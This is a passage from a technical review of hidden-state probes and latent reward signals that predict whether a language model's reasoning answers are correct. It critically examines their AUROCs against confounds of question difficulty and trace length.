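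Du and colleagues ran the model for 64 passes on one-digit arithmetic problems and decoded the states at four points. For (3 × 2) + 1, the top candidate was 6 after 32 and 48 passes, then changed to the correct answer, 7. For (8 − 2) + 2, the top candidate was 6 after 32 passes and stayed 6 until the end, with the correct answer, 8, in third place. In both problems 6 is the result of the first operation, so the failed trajectory seems to have stopped halfway through the problem.

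For the plots, Du and colleagues sampled 100 trajectories for each problem in SVAMP, a set of grade-school word problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. The correct trajectories follow compact paths to similar end points, while the incorrect ones are more dispersed. They report that the two groups differ in all 1,654 SVAMP problems and all 179 MBPP problems they kept. That is far more questions than Latent-GRPO's plots cover, and each comparison is within one question. But they give no number for how well the groups separate on each problem, and the correct trajectories may again be compact because they agree on an answer rather than because the answer is correct.

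Du and colleagues also computed summary statistics over all the samples in each dataset. Correct trajectories had higher entropy and lower effective rank, which they interpret as richer information with less noise. This interpretation is doubtful because the two statistics are closely related. Both are computed from the singular values of a matrix of token vectors, which measure how much the matrix spreads along its main directions. Entropy is calculated from the squared singular values, scaled to sum to 1, and effective rank is the exponential of the same entropy calculated without squaring. It isn't clear why entropy should measure information and effective rank should measure noise. The statistics also pool all the questions, so the differences may be between easy and hard questions.

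The classifier is a two-layer Transformer, the same kind of network that language models use. It receives the trajectory as a sequence of vectors, each averaged over the tokens of the output, and predicts whether the answer is correct. Du and colleagues call it lightweight, and it does run much faster than the model. But its published dimensions imply about 600 million parameters, roughly a sixth as many as Huginn has. They trained it on five trajectories per training question (50 for MBPP, which has few questions). These are the AUROCs on test questions:

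| Tokens averaged | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.742 | 0.980 | 0.595 | 0.742 |
| Last 10 | 0.863 | 0.987 | 0.644 | 0.773 |
| All | 0.884 | 0.987 | 0.671 | 0.807 |

The almost perfect SVAMP figure comes from an unusual set of answers. Du and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of the 1,000 test questions. All 20 were wrong for 454 questions and all 20 were right for 486, so only 60 questions had a mixture. On such data, a score could have an AUROC above 0.99 even if it gave every answer to the same question the same value.

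To use the classifier as a reward, LTO looks for a distribution over trajectories, $\pi$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\,[r(x,z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,z)$ is the classifier's score for trajectory $z$ on question $x$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's original distribution. The second term is a penalty for moving away from it. The solution gives each trajectory its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution without changing the model:

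1. Sample 20 trajectories and find the highest score, $r_{\max}$.
2. Pick one of the 20 at random and accept it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$.
3. Repeat step 2 until a trajectory is accepted, and give its answer.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a trajectory that scores 0.1 below the best has a 37% chance of acceptance each time it is sampled. With $\beta = 0.01$, the chance is 0.005%, so the method nearly always returns the top-scoring answer. Du and colleagues keep some randomness because the classifier makes mistakes, and always taking the maximum would favor answers it scores too high.

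| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 32.6% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 27.8% |
| Majority vote among 20 | 33.3% | 51.1% | 50.4% | 28.8% |
| LTO | 38.5% | 53.8% | 51.7% | 29.9% |

The gain on SVAMP is only 2.1 points, which seems poor for a classifier with an AUROC of 0.987. But selection can help only on the questions with a mixture of answers, so 54.6% was the most that any method could reach with these samples. Du and colleagues also ran the model with fewer passes, which made its answers more varied. Subtracting the questions on which every answer was correct gives the number of *mixed* questions that each method got right, assuming that the accuracies come from the same sets of answers:

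| Passes | Mixed questions | One answer | Majority vote | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 136 | 66 | 64 | 123 |
| 24 | 86 | 47 | 45 | 81 |
| 32 | 60 | 31 | 25 | 53 |

LTO chose a correct answer for about 90% of the mixed questions, while a single answer was correct about half the time. LTO was choosing between answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the improvement. The result is therefore much better evidence for separation within questions than the AUROC of 0.987. The classifier also had to apply what it learned from other questions. Majority voting did no better than a single answer, so the classifier isn't just recognising the most common answer.

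There are two reservations. SVAMP's problems are variations on a set of seed problems, so if variants of one seed are in both the training and test sets, the classifier has already seen questions similar to the test questions. A classifier of this size could also have learned to do some of the arithmetic, which in SVAMP takes only two or three operations.

### Probes on ordinary language models

Most models lack Huginn's repeated block, but their layers also produce a sequence of states. Du and colleagues treated this sequence as a trajectory and trained the same kind of classifier for several ordinary models. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SVAMP rose from 47.3% to 77.6%, compared with 59.8% for majority voting. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GPQA rose from 34.7% to 49.0%.

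These larger gains need some care, because the samples for a question differed in their prompts. To get different hidden states, Du and colleagues put a new worked example in front of the question each time. Some examples help a model more than others, and a classifier could do well partly by recognising the helpful ones. Accuracy is also a poor guide here. The classifier for OLMo-7B on GSM8K was right 89.6% of the time, but the model itself was wrong 87.6% of the time. (Its AUROC of 0.85 does show that it learned something.)

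According to *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025), the probes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Anqi Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) detect when an intermediate answer is likely to be correct. The model can then stop instead of generating more tokens for a problem it has already solved. Each probe is specific to one model.

Others use the probe's score to decide when to intervene. Sun and colleagues tried adding "Wait, let me double check" whenever the model was about to answer, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 30.5 points. Adding it only to traces that the probe flagged as likely failures reduced the loss to 0.7 points. The best text insertion, a cue to write another step, raised accuracy by 0.9 points when limited to flagged traces. The probe had an AUROC around 0.85 and flagged 12.3% of the traces, or about 162, but only 90 of those were wrong, so nearly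 half of the flags were false alarms. The extra step corrected 26 of the wrong answers and made 14 correct answers wrong.

*Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions of answer correctness to change the hidden states while the model is writing. The method first passes each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a long vector as a few mostly inactive features. For the main model, Open-Reasoner-7B, it uses 10 features from layer 20. A small Transformer learns to predict from these features whether the final answer will be correct, and its prediction gives each token a score. If the current token's score is low, or if the model had low confidence in its previous token, the method moves the features a short way in the direction that raises the score fastest and adds the corresponding change to the hidden state.

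Selective steering raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.8% on MATH-500 and from 32.3% to 39.4% on GPQA Diamond. On each of two AIME contests, it raised the number of solved problems from 5 to 8 out of 30. In a matched sample of 398 traces, steering corrected about 69 wrong answers and made about 31 correct answers wrong. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, selective steering raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, while steering at every token lowered it to 45%.

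These gains suggest that the score is informative, but they don't show how well it separates correct from incorrect traces. Li and colleagues plot higher scores for correct traces on every benchmark, with smaller gaps on GPQA Diamond and a set of inequality problems. Since the model wrote one trace per question, the plots compare correct traces on some questions with incorrect traces on others. A control that moved the same states by the same distance in random directions would show whether the learned direction matters.

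The training labels also make the early scores hard to interpret. Li and colleagues give every token in a trace the label of the final answer. At the first token, the rollouts for a question have not yet diverged, so the best possible prediction is the model's success rate on that question. An accurate early score therefore estimates the question's difficulty, and changing the hidden state to raise that score may make the state more like those typical of easier questions.

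### When the difference appears in a trace

Sun and colleagues measured how far the last layer's hidden state moves from one step to the next on GSM8K. The average distance between the first two steps was almost the same for correct and incorrect traces (170.1 and 169.8), but incorrect traces moved less towards the end. Between the last two steps, the average was 79.9 for correct traces and 75.7 for incorrect ones, and from the last step to the answer marker it was 115.0 and 101.6. Cosine distance shows the same pattern (0.35 and 0.29 for the final move), so longer vectors alone don't explain the gap.

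Probes show the same pattern. Those given only the states from the first two or three steps had an average AUROC between 0.61 and 0.63, compared with 0.83 for those given the late features. Correct and incorrect solutions apparently start out alike and diverge late, at least in one 8-billion-parameter model on short problems.

Vilas and colleagues studied much longer traces without training a probe. They cut each trace into $N$ segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each segment. For one layer, let $v_n$ be the change from segment $n-1$ to segment $n$, and $u$ the change from the first segment to the last. They compute three quantities and average each over the layers:

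$$\text{Net} = \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N} \lVert v_n \rVert, \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N} \frac{v_n \cdot u}{\lVert v_n \rVert \lVert u \rVert}.$$

Net change measures how much the hidden state changes overall, cumulative change measures the total distance it travels, and alignment measures how consistently it moves towards its final state. For three reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters, on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and route-planning problems, the average AUROCs were 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for alignment. Correct traces had more net change, less cumulative change and better alignment, and Vilas and colleagues conclude that incorrect reasoning takes a less direct path.

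All three quantities also depend on length. Suppose the state makes steps of equal size $s$ in unrelated directions. In a space with many dimensions, such steps are nearly at right angles, so $\lVert u \rVert \approx s\sqrt{N-1}$ and the average cosine is about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, net change is then 0.22$s$, cumulative change 19$s$ and alignment 0.23. For one of 20,000 tokens, they are 0.16$s$, 39$s$ and 0.16. The longer trace looks worse on every measure, although the two differ only in length. Models tend to write more when they get a problem wrong, so part of the signal could be length.

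Vilas and colleagues report that choosing the shortest of five answers was 1.4 points less accurate on average than majority voting, while selecting with their measures was 2.6 points more accurate. The comparison isn't quite even, because their method falls back on a majority vote when no trace passes its threshold, and the shortest-answer rule has no fallback.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compare their measure with length directly. They call it StALT, for spatiotemporal amplitude of latent transition. It measures how much the hidden state changes from one token to the next, and gives more weight to the layers that change the token's vector the most:

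$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell} W_{t,\ell}\,\lVert h_{t,\ell} - h_{t-1,\ell} \rVert, \qquad W_{t,\ell} \propto e^{\lVert h_{t,\ell} - h_{t,\ell-1} \rVert/\tau}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 1. In a small Qwen3 model, the difference between correct and incorrect traces was largest near the end, where correct ones changed more. The next table gives the AUROC of StALT, followed by that of a rule that prefers answers with fewer tokens:

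| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro, STEM | MMLU-Pro, non-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
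| gpt-oss-20b | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.72 |

StALT did better than the token count in 9 of the 25 cases, tied in 4 and did worse in 12. All 9 wins were on Qwen3 models, the family in which Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern. StALT contains some information beyond length, since it still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers of similar length, but these results give little practical reason to prefer it to counting tokens.

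The signal is weaker on questions that depend more on knowledge than calculation. For the Qwen3 models, StALT's AUROC fell from 0.77–0.80 on the science and engineering subjects in MMLU-Pro to 0.68–0.70 on the others, with particularly small differences in history and law. Furuya and Tanimura take this as a sign that StALT tracks reasoning rather than recall. The token count's AUROC also fell, from 0.73–0.78 to 0.68–0.69. Perhaps hard calculations take longer, while failing to recall a legal rule doesn't make a response longer.

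StALT's weighting over layers is nearly all-or-nothing for Qwen3. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 is 0.7771 at every temperature tested from near 0 to 10. At temperatures near 0, only the layer with the largest change counts, so StALT effectively reads one layer per token. Hidden states in Qwen3 lengthen sharply in the last layers, so that layer may often be one where the vectors are simply long.

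They also replaced distances with cosine similarities and got AUROCs as low as 0.16. The direction of the changes seems to carry much the same information as their size, although they conclude that correctness shows up more in the size. A similarity is high when little changes, so its AUROC should fall below 0.5 if correct traces change direction more. Reversing the sign turns the three Qwen3 results on GSM8K from 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 into 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84, slightly better than the 0.79, 0.82 and 0.82 for plain distances between successive tokens. On MATH-500, the reversed scores are a little worse than those for distances.

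On MATH-500, StALT computed from only the first half of the trace had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.73 for the three Qwen3 models, compared with 0.78, 0.69 and 0.74 for the whole trace. Vilas and colleagues also found AUROCs above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. These tests pool different questions, and the start of a trace may already show that a question is hard, which could explain why the signal appears early here despite the late divergence on GSM8K.

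One experiment compares early traces for the same question. Vilas and colleagues generated the first 2,000 tokens of five traces, used a random forest (a non-linear classifier built from decision trees) to choose one, and finished only that one. The chosen trace was more accurate than a majority vote among all five in seven of nine cases, by about 2 points on average, and the method used 61% fewer tokens. A single trace picked at random would usually do worse than a vote, so the hidden states of correct and incorrect traces for the same question probably differ somewhat early on. But the margins are small, amounting to one or two problems on AIME.

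### Methods that read only one position

If correct and incorrect traces differ most near the end, a classifier that reads one late position should do almost as well as one that reads the whole trace. In the GSM8K tests by Sun and colleagues, a classifier reading only the state just before the answer marker had an average AUROC of 0.81, and adding the change in state over the last step raised it by only 0.02. For Huginn on GSM8K, a classifier reading the last ten output tokens scored 0.863, and one reading all tokens scored 0.884.

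The exact position matters more. Furuya and Tanimura computed StALT separately for the reasoning and for the answer that follows it. On MATH-500, the reasoning alone gave 0.78, 0.70 and 0.75 for the three Qwen3 models, as good as the full trace, while the answer alone gave 0.63, 0.55 and 0.57. This is only indirect evidence about single states, because StALT measures movement over many tokens. But it agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that similarity between hidden states distinguished correct rollouts just before the boxed answer and not at the last token. CLUE uses the state where the reasoning ends, which looks like a good choice. Latent-GRPO uses the last token of the rollout, after the answer, where the signal may already be weaker.

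CLUE's activation delta is also similar to the vector $u$ of Vilas and colleagues, but it uses single tokens instead of 500-token averages. Net change uses only the length of $u$, whereas CLUE also uses the direction of its delta. Unlike cumulative and aligned change, neither measure depends on the path between the start and end states. A trace that contains an error and its correction therefore gets the same CLUE score as one that goes straight to the answer, if both start and end in the same states. This is no disadvantage when choosing among finished answers, but in training it means that the reward can't distinguish useful steps from wasted ones.

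## Separating the quality of an answer from the difficulty of the question

A probe can get a high pooled AUROC by detecting hard questions, but a probe used for GRPO must detect wrong *answers*. Several studies from 2026 distinguish between these two abilities.

### Two kinds of pairs

Bulut's decomposition of the pooled AUROC comes from sorting the correct–incorrect pairs into two kinds. In $N_w$ of them, both answers are to the same question, and the score orders a share $A_w$ correctly, counting ties as half. In the other $N_b$ pairs, the answers are to different questions, and the share is $A_b$. The average over all pairs is

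$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_w A_w + N_b A_b}{N_w + N_b} = \lambda A_w + (1-\lambda) A_b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_w}{N_w + N_b}.$$

Here $A_w$ is the within-question AUROC and $A_b$ is the between-question AUROC. To see how small $\lambda$ gets, take $Q$ questions with equally many answers each, and let $p_q$ be the share of correct answers to question $q$. Counting pairs gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{Q} \cdot \frac{\text{mean of } p_q(1-p_q)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

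where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_q$. The second fraction is 1 if all questions are equally hard and smaller otherwise. So $\lambda$ is at most $1/Q$, and it shrinks further as the questions differ more in difficulty. With one answer per question, it is zero.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, but only one answer to the hard question is. Every answer to the easy question gets a score of 1, and every answer to the hard one gets a score of 0.

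| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.5 |
| Easy question | Hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is (4.5 + 4.5 + 81 + 0) / 100 = 0.90, even though the score doesn't distinguish between answers to the same question. Here $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5, and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

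Pooled AUROC can also be low for a score that orders the answers to each question perfectly. With the same twenty answers, such a score would have a pooled AUROC of 0.19 if it put every answer to the hard question above every answer to the easy one.

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts on real answers from five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Their scores came from output probabilities rather than hidden states, but the evaluation problem is the same. One score was the gap in log-probability between the most probable next token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the answer. On average, 99.05% of the pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer came from different questions. The score ordered 80.1% of those pairs correctly, but only 58.3% of the pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost identical to the between-question figure.

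Part of that gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which are easy to tell apart and provide no pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. When Zhou and colleagues left those questions out, average certainty still ranked questions by difficulty slightly better than certainty ranked answers to the same question (0.666 against 0.615), but the difference was within the margin of error.

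### What difficulty alone can score

A pooled AUROC can be high even when the score uses no information about the individual answer. Bulut tested this on 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, scoring each answer by the share of the *other* answers to the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other answer, so the score only recorded whether that answer was correct. This crude estimate of difficulty had an AUROC of 0.873. On GPQA Diamond, with 256 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same method reached 0.917.

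Studies have reported AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95 for probes that predict reasoning outcomes from hidden states. Bulut got a score within that range without using the trace or even the text of the question. An AUROC of 0.87 is therefore no evidence that a probe detects something other than question difficulty. Because the datasets differ, the comparison doesn't show that any particular probe was detecting difficulty.

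The within-question AUROC of Bulut's score is exactly 0. Suppose six of eight answers are correct. Each correct answer then has five correct answers among the other seven, and each incorrect one has six. The score therefore ranks every incorrect answer above every correct one, and with GRPO it would train the model towards its mistakes. (Nobody would use it that way, since computing it requires a checker. But it is a clean example of a good pooled AUROC from a score that is wrong about every pair that matters to GRPO.)

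Estimating a question's difficulty doesn't require other answers to the same question. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a linear probe to predict which programming tasks a model would solve, based on its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, solved 40.1% of 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark at the first attempt. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks.

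Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then subtracted the part linearly predicted by prompt length from each of the vector's 2,560 numbers. The probe still reached 0.842, so it was using much more than length.

This state is the same for every answer the model might sample, so the probe's within-question AUROC is 0.5 by construction. The probe predicts the model's chance of success on a task.

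With one sample per task, we can't tell how accurately the probe predicts the model's chance of solving a task. A task that the model solves three times in ten looks like an easy one if the single attempt succeeds. Several samples per task would fix this. The study also doesn't show whether the hidden state contains something like an assessment of the model's own ability or only information about the kind of task. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and a baseline that used those labels or the words of the prompt might have predicted success almost as well as the probe.

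For latent rewards, the result is most useful as a baseline. Every later token can draw on the prompt, so a probe on the finished answer may pick up the same information. On these 444 tasks, such a probe would have to beat 0.881, rather than 0.5, to show that it also picks up information from the answer.

### The first tokens of a trace

In 2025 Joey David reported that a probe on hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. If the probe was detecting the quality of the attempt, one could abandon bad rollouts almost immediately. But David's data had one trace per problem, so $\lambda$ was zero.

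Bulut rebuilt the experiment with public data: 256 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. He ran the answers' tokens through a compressed copy of that model to recover the hidden states. For the pooled test, he used eight answers per problem. For the within-question test, he used all 256 answers to each of the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect ones. Those 22 problems accounted for 94% of all incorrect answers.

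| Tokens generated | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Within-question AUROC, centred states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

The pooled result matched David's closely, but the same probe performed at chance within a question. The 95% interval at four tokens runs from 0.466 to 0.527, so it is unlikely that this probe missed a useful average signal through bad luck.

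The pooled AUROC also fell quickly as the model wrote more. Bulut attributes the drop to information about the problem, which is still present in the states just after the prompt but fades from the latest token's state as the model continues. A signal about the attempt should grow as the attempt proceeds, so the decline is further evidence that the probe was detecting properties of the problem.

One objection is that training a probe on pooled data does little to make it learn a within-question direction, even if one exists. Bulut checked this after the main analysis by subtracting each problem's mean state before training, which removes anything that all the answers to a problem share. The last column shows the results on held-out problems. The highest AUROC was 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), at 32 tokens. So there may be a small signal that transfers between problems, but it is far too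 weak to select answers with.

He also fitted a separate probe to each of the 22 problems. Three of the probes separated successes from failures well at four tokens, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92, but their problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of those problems, the successful answers were four to six times as long as the failed ones, because in the failures the model had skipped the reasoning and just answered. The third problem had no such difference in length and looks like a real early divergence.

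In his other, smaller test, Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once on held-out problems. Two models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, answered problems from MATH. A baseline classifier predicted success from the human difficulty rating, the topic, five simple statistics of the problem's text and which model was answering. A second classifier also used fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, including measures of entropy and of how the hidden state moved. The AUROC rose by 0.026 (95% interval −0.054 to 0.167), from about 0.83 to 0.85.

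That interval includes both no gain and a substantial gain, as expected with 33 test runs. For Gemma, the baseline AUROC was already perfect, so it could not improve. For Ministral, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76 on 17 runs. I put much more weight on the reconstruction, whose intervals are far narrower.

Bulut's own runs used two small models in compressed form, and the reconstruction covers one model, mathematics only, and the first 512 tokens. He doesn't claim that hidden states never contain information about the attempt, and says that later positions, larger models or other subjects could give a different answer. He predicts, but hasn't tested, that the high AUROCs Anqi Zhang and colleagues found for probes on intermediate answers would shrink substantially under the same controls.

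### Later in the trace

A null result early in a solution is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that correct and incorrect solutions diverge late. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern within questions. Certainty over the first few hundred tokens was nearly useless for ranking answers to the same question, while certainty over the last few hundred was somewhat informative. For ranking questions by difficulty, however, the first 1,000 tokens were nearly as good as the whole answer. The best segment for ranking answers was usually the final answer itself, and even that had an average within-question AUROC of only 0.633.

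*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports some of the highest pooled AUROCs for hidden states. Its probe scored above 0.9 for five of nine models. In a comparison on 200 held-out problems, the probe reached 0.953, while asking the model five times and measuring agreement reached 0.823. The study then controlled for difficulty by sampling five traces for each of 50 problems and comparing the probe's scores for correct and incorrect traces on the same problem. According to Bulut, the gaps were as small as 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.54 if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Although this is the low end of the results, it shows that a high pooled AUROC does not guarantee that a probe can distinguish correct from incorrect traces on the same problem.

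### When a wrong answer comes early

Comparing answers to the same question holds difficulty constant, but the answers can still differ in length, layout and how soon the model commits to a conclusion.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a within-question signal and traced much of it to timing. He studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. In each logic puzzle, the model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin applied a linear probe to the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each response, keeping only responses that had not stated an answer by then.

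On the first set of puzzles, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. But a classifier given only the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof reached 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline. On these, the baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

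The probe did better at comparing answers to the same question than its pooled AUROC would suggest, although the results so far make it look like another probe that mostly detects difficulty. It ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

To see where this came from, Kirin used a larger set of 237 pairs from the same puzzles, scoring each answer with a probe that had not trained on its question. The probe ranked 71% of these pairs correctly:

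- In 185 pairs, the model stated the incorrect answer sooner than the correct one. The probe was right on 76% of them.
- In the other 52 pairs, it was right on 52%.

The probe was therefore at chance wherever the incorrect answer didn't come first, though with 52 pairs a moderate signal could have gone unnoticed. Kirin suggests that the model sometimes reaches a wrong answer too quickly and that the probe detects this. The timing matters even more for a reward computed after the rollout is finished, because a rule that preferred the later answer would then rank 78% of the pairs correctly, more than the probe does.

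The signal can also be detected without hidden states. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the same text was right on 75% of the 73 held-out pairs and 76% of the 237. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned for this task, did about as well as the probe. The effect has not been established elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs correctly on a model closely related to Ouro-RLTT, and both intervals include chance.

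Kirin also tested finished answers, which is closer to how CLUE works. On 39 questions where the four sampled answers included both correct and incorrect ones, a probe on the complete answers chose a correct one 34 times, where random picks would average 23. A selector that used only simple features, such as length and the presence of a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most of these sets of four contained a response with no readable answer, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly. Kirin then resampled until all four answers were readable. On the 32 questions that then had both correct and incorrect answers, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the simple selector 24 times, where random picks would average 20.7. The probe seems to separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, but the sample is too small to show that it does better than the simple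 features.

Length is an awkward confound because its relation to correctness changes between settings. Wrong answers came too early on Kirin's puzzles and were much shorter on two of Bulut's problems, but in Vilas and colleagues' longer traces, models tended to write more when they were wrong. A reward that had learned one of these patterns would favour incorrect rollouts where the opposite holds, and training on it would push the model to write more or less regardless of whether that helped.

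### What survives controls for length and difficulty

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Their main probe is a small Transformer that reads hidden states from two middle-to-late layers at each step of the trace and predicts whether the final answer is correct.

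| Predictor | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Same probe, after controls | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| Classifier on features of the text | 0.778 | 0.773 |

As a control, Subhnil and colleagues removed the part of the probe's score that five variables predicted: the length of the trace, the problem's difficulty rating, its source, the length of the answer and whether the answer was a number. The remaining score had an AUROC of about 0.73. The text classifier had no access to hidden states and used eleven features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The probe beat it by less than 0.05, the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful lead. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the hidden states contained information that those features lacked.

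The AUROC of 0.73 includes the effect of any differences in difficulty that the rating misses, so it isn't a within-question AUROC. The rating describes a problem's difficulty in general, and two problems with the same rating may differ a lot in difficulty for a particular model. The test set also contains more than 10,000 problems, so pairs of traces from the same problem make up less than 0.01% of all pairs. The dataset has at least four traces for every problem, enough to compute a within-question AUROC directly, but the published results don't include one.

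Some evidence suggests that this probe does more than estimate difficulty. Subhnil and colleagues restarted incorrect traces from many intermediate points, usually eight or sixteen times each, and recorded how often the model still reached the correct answer. The failures fell into three types. In a *capability gap*, the model hardly ever succeeds, even from the start. In a *near miss*, it could still have succeeded at every point tested. In the remaining traces, which I'll call *derailed*, success was possible until some step and very unlikely afterwards.

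The probe for the 8-billion-parameter model scored 80% of capability gaps above 0.5, the threshold for predicting a correct answer. An accurate estimate of difficulty would give them low scores, since the model almost never solves those problems. The probe also scored 81% of derailed traces above 0.5, but only 47% of near misses. It may respond partly to whether the model has settled on an answer, right or wrong. The model has not settled on one by the end of a near miss, but it may finish a derailed trace confidently.

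That order would be undesirable in a reward because, if it also holds within a single problem, GRPO would tend to favour derailed traces over near misses in groups with no correct rollout. A second probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on the success rates from the restarts, ranked near misses above derailed traces, so the hidden states alone don't determine the order. The two probes also differed in other parts of their design, so the difference in labels may not fully explain the reversal.

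Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a trace derails. The simplest rule places it at a fixed fraction of the trace's length, because derailments tend to come late (at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger). For the 4-billion-parameter model, this rule picked a step within two of the correct step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained specifically for the task did so 46.3% of the time on average, and did worse than the rule in all ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, with no clear improvement under the other. For the larger model, the one probe they tested reached at most 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

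They also tried a distance measure, which is the closest of these tests to a centroid method. For each step of 76 derailed traces, they computed how far its hidden state lay from the states of correct traces for the *same problem*. This distance had an AUROC near 0.5 for picking out the derailing step at every layer they tested. This suggests that a trace need not move away from the correct ones at the step where it goes wrong. The result is compatible with the single-question plots for Latent-GRPO, which compare whole rollouts at their last token.

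These localisation results may understate what the hidden states contain. The labels are noisy because they come from a few restarts at every second step. For about half of the traces, the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

### What a reward within a group can use

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the group of answers to the same question, so any part of a latent reward that reflects only the question's difficulty cancels. It then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the remaining differences are tiny and random, this makes the advantages as large as they would be for a good reward, and the model trains on noise.

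To estimate the average advantages that a given AUROC produces, we can assume a large group of rollouts, half of them correct, in which the scores of correct and incorrect rollouts are normally distributed with equal spread. A checker would give correct rollouts an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. With a within-question AUROC of 0.583, the same-question figure from Zhou and colleagues, the averages are +0.15 and −0.15, with a lot of noise around both. Using the pooled AUROC of 0.799 instead would overestimate them at about ±0.51, more than three times as large.

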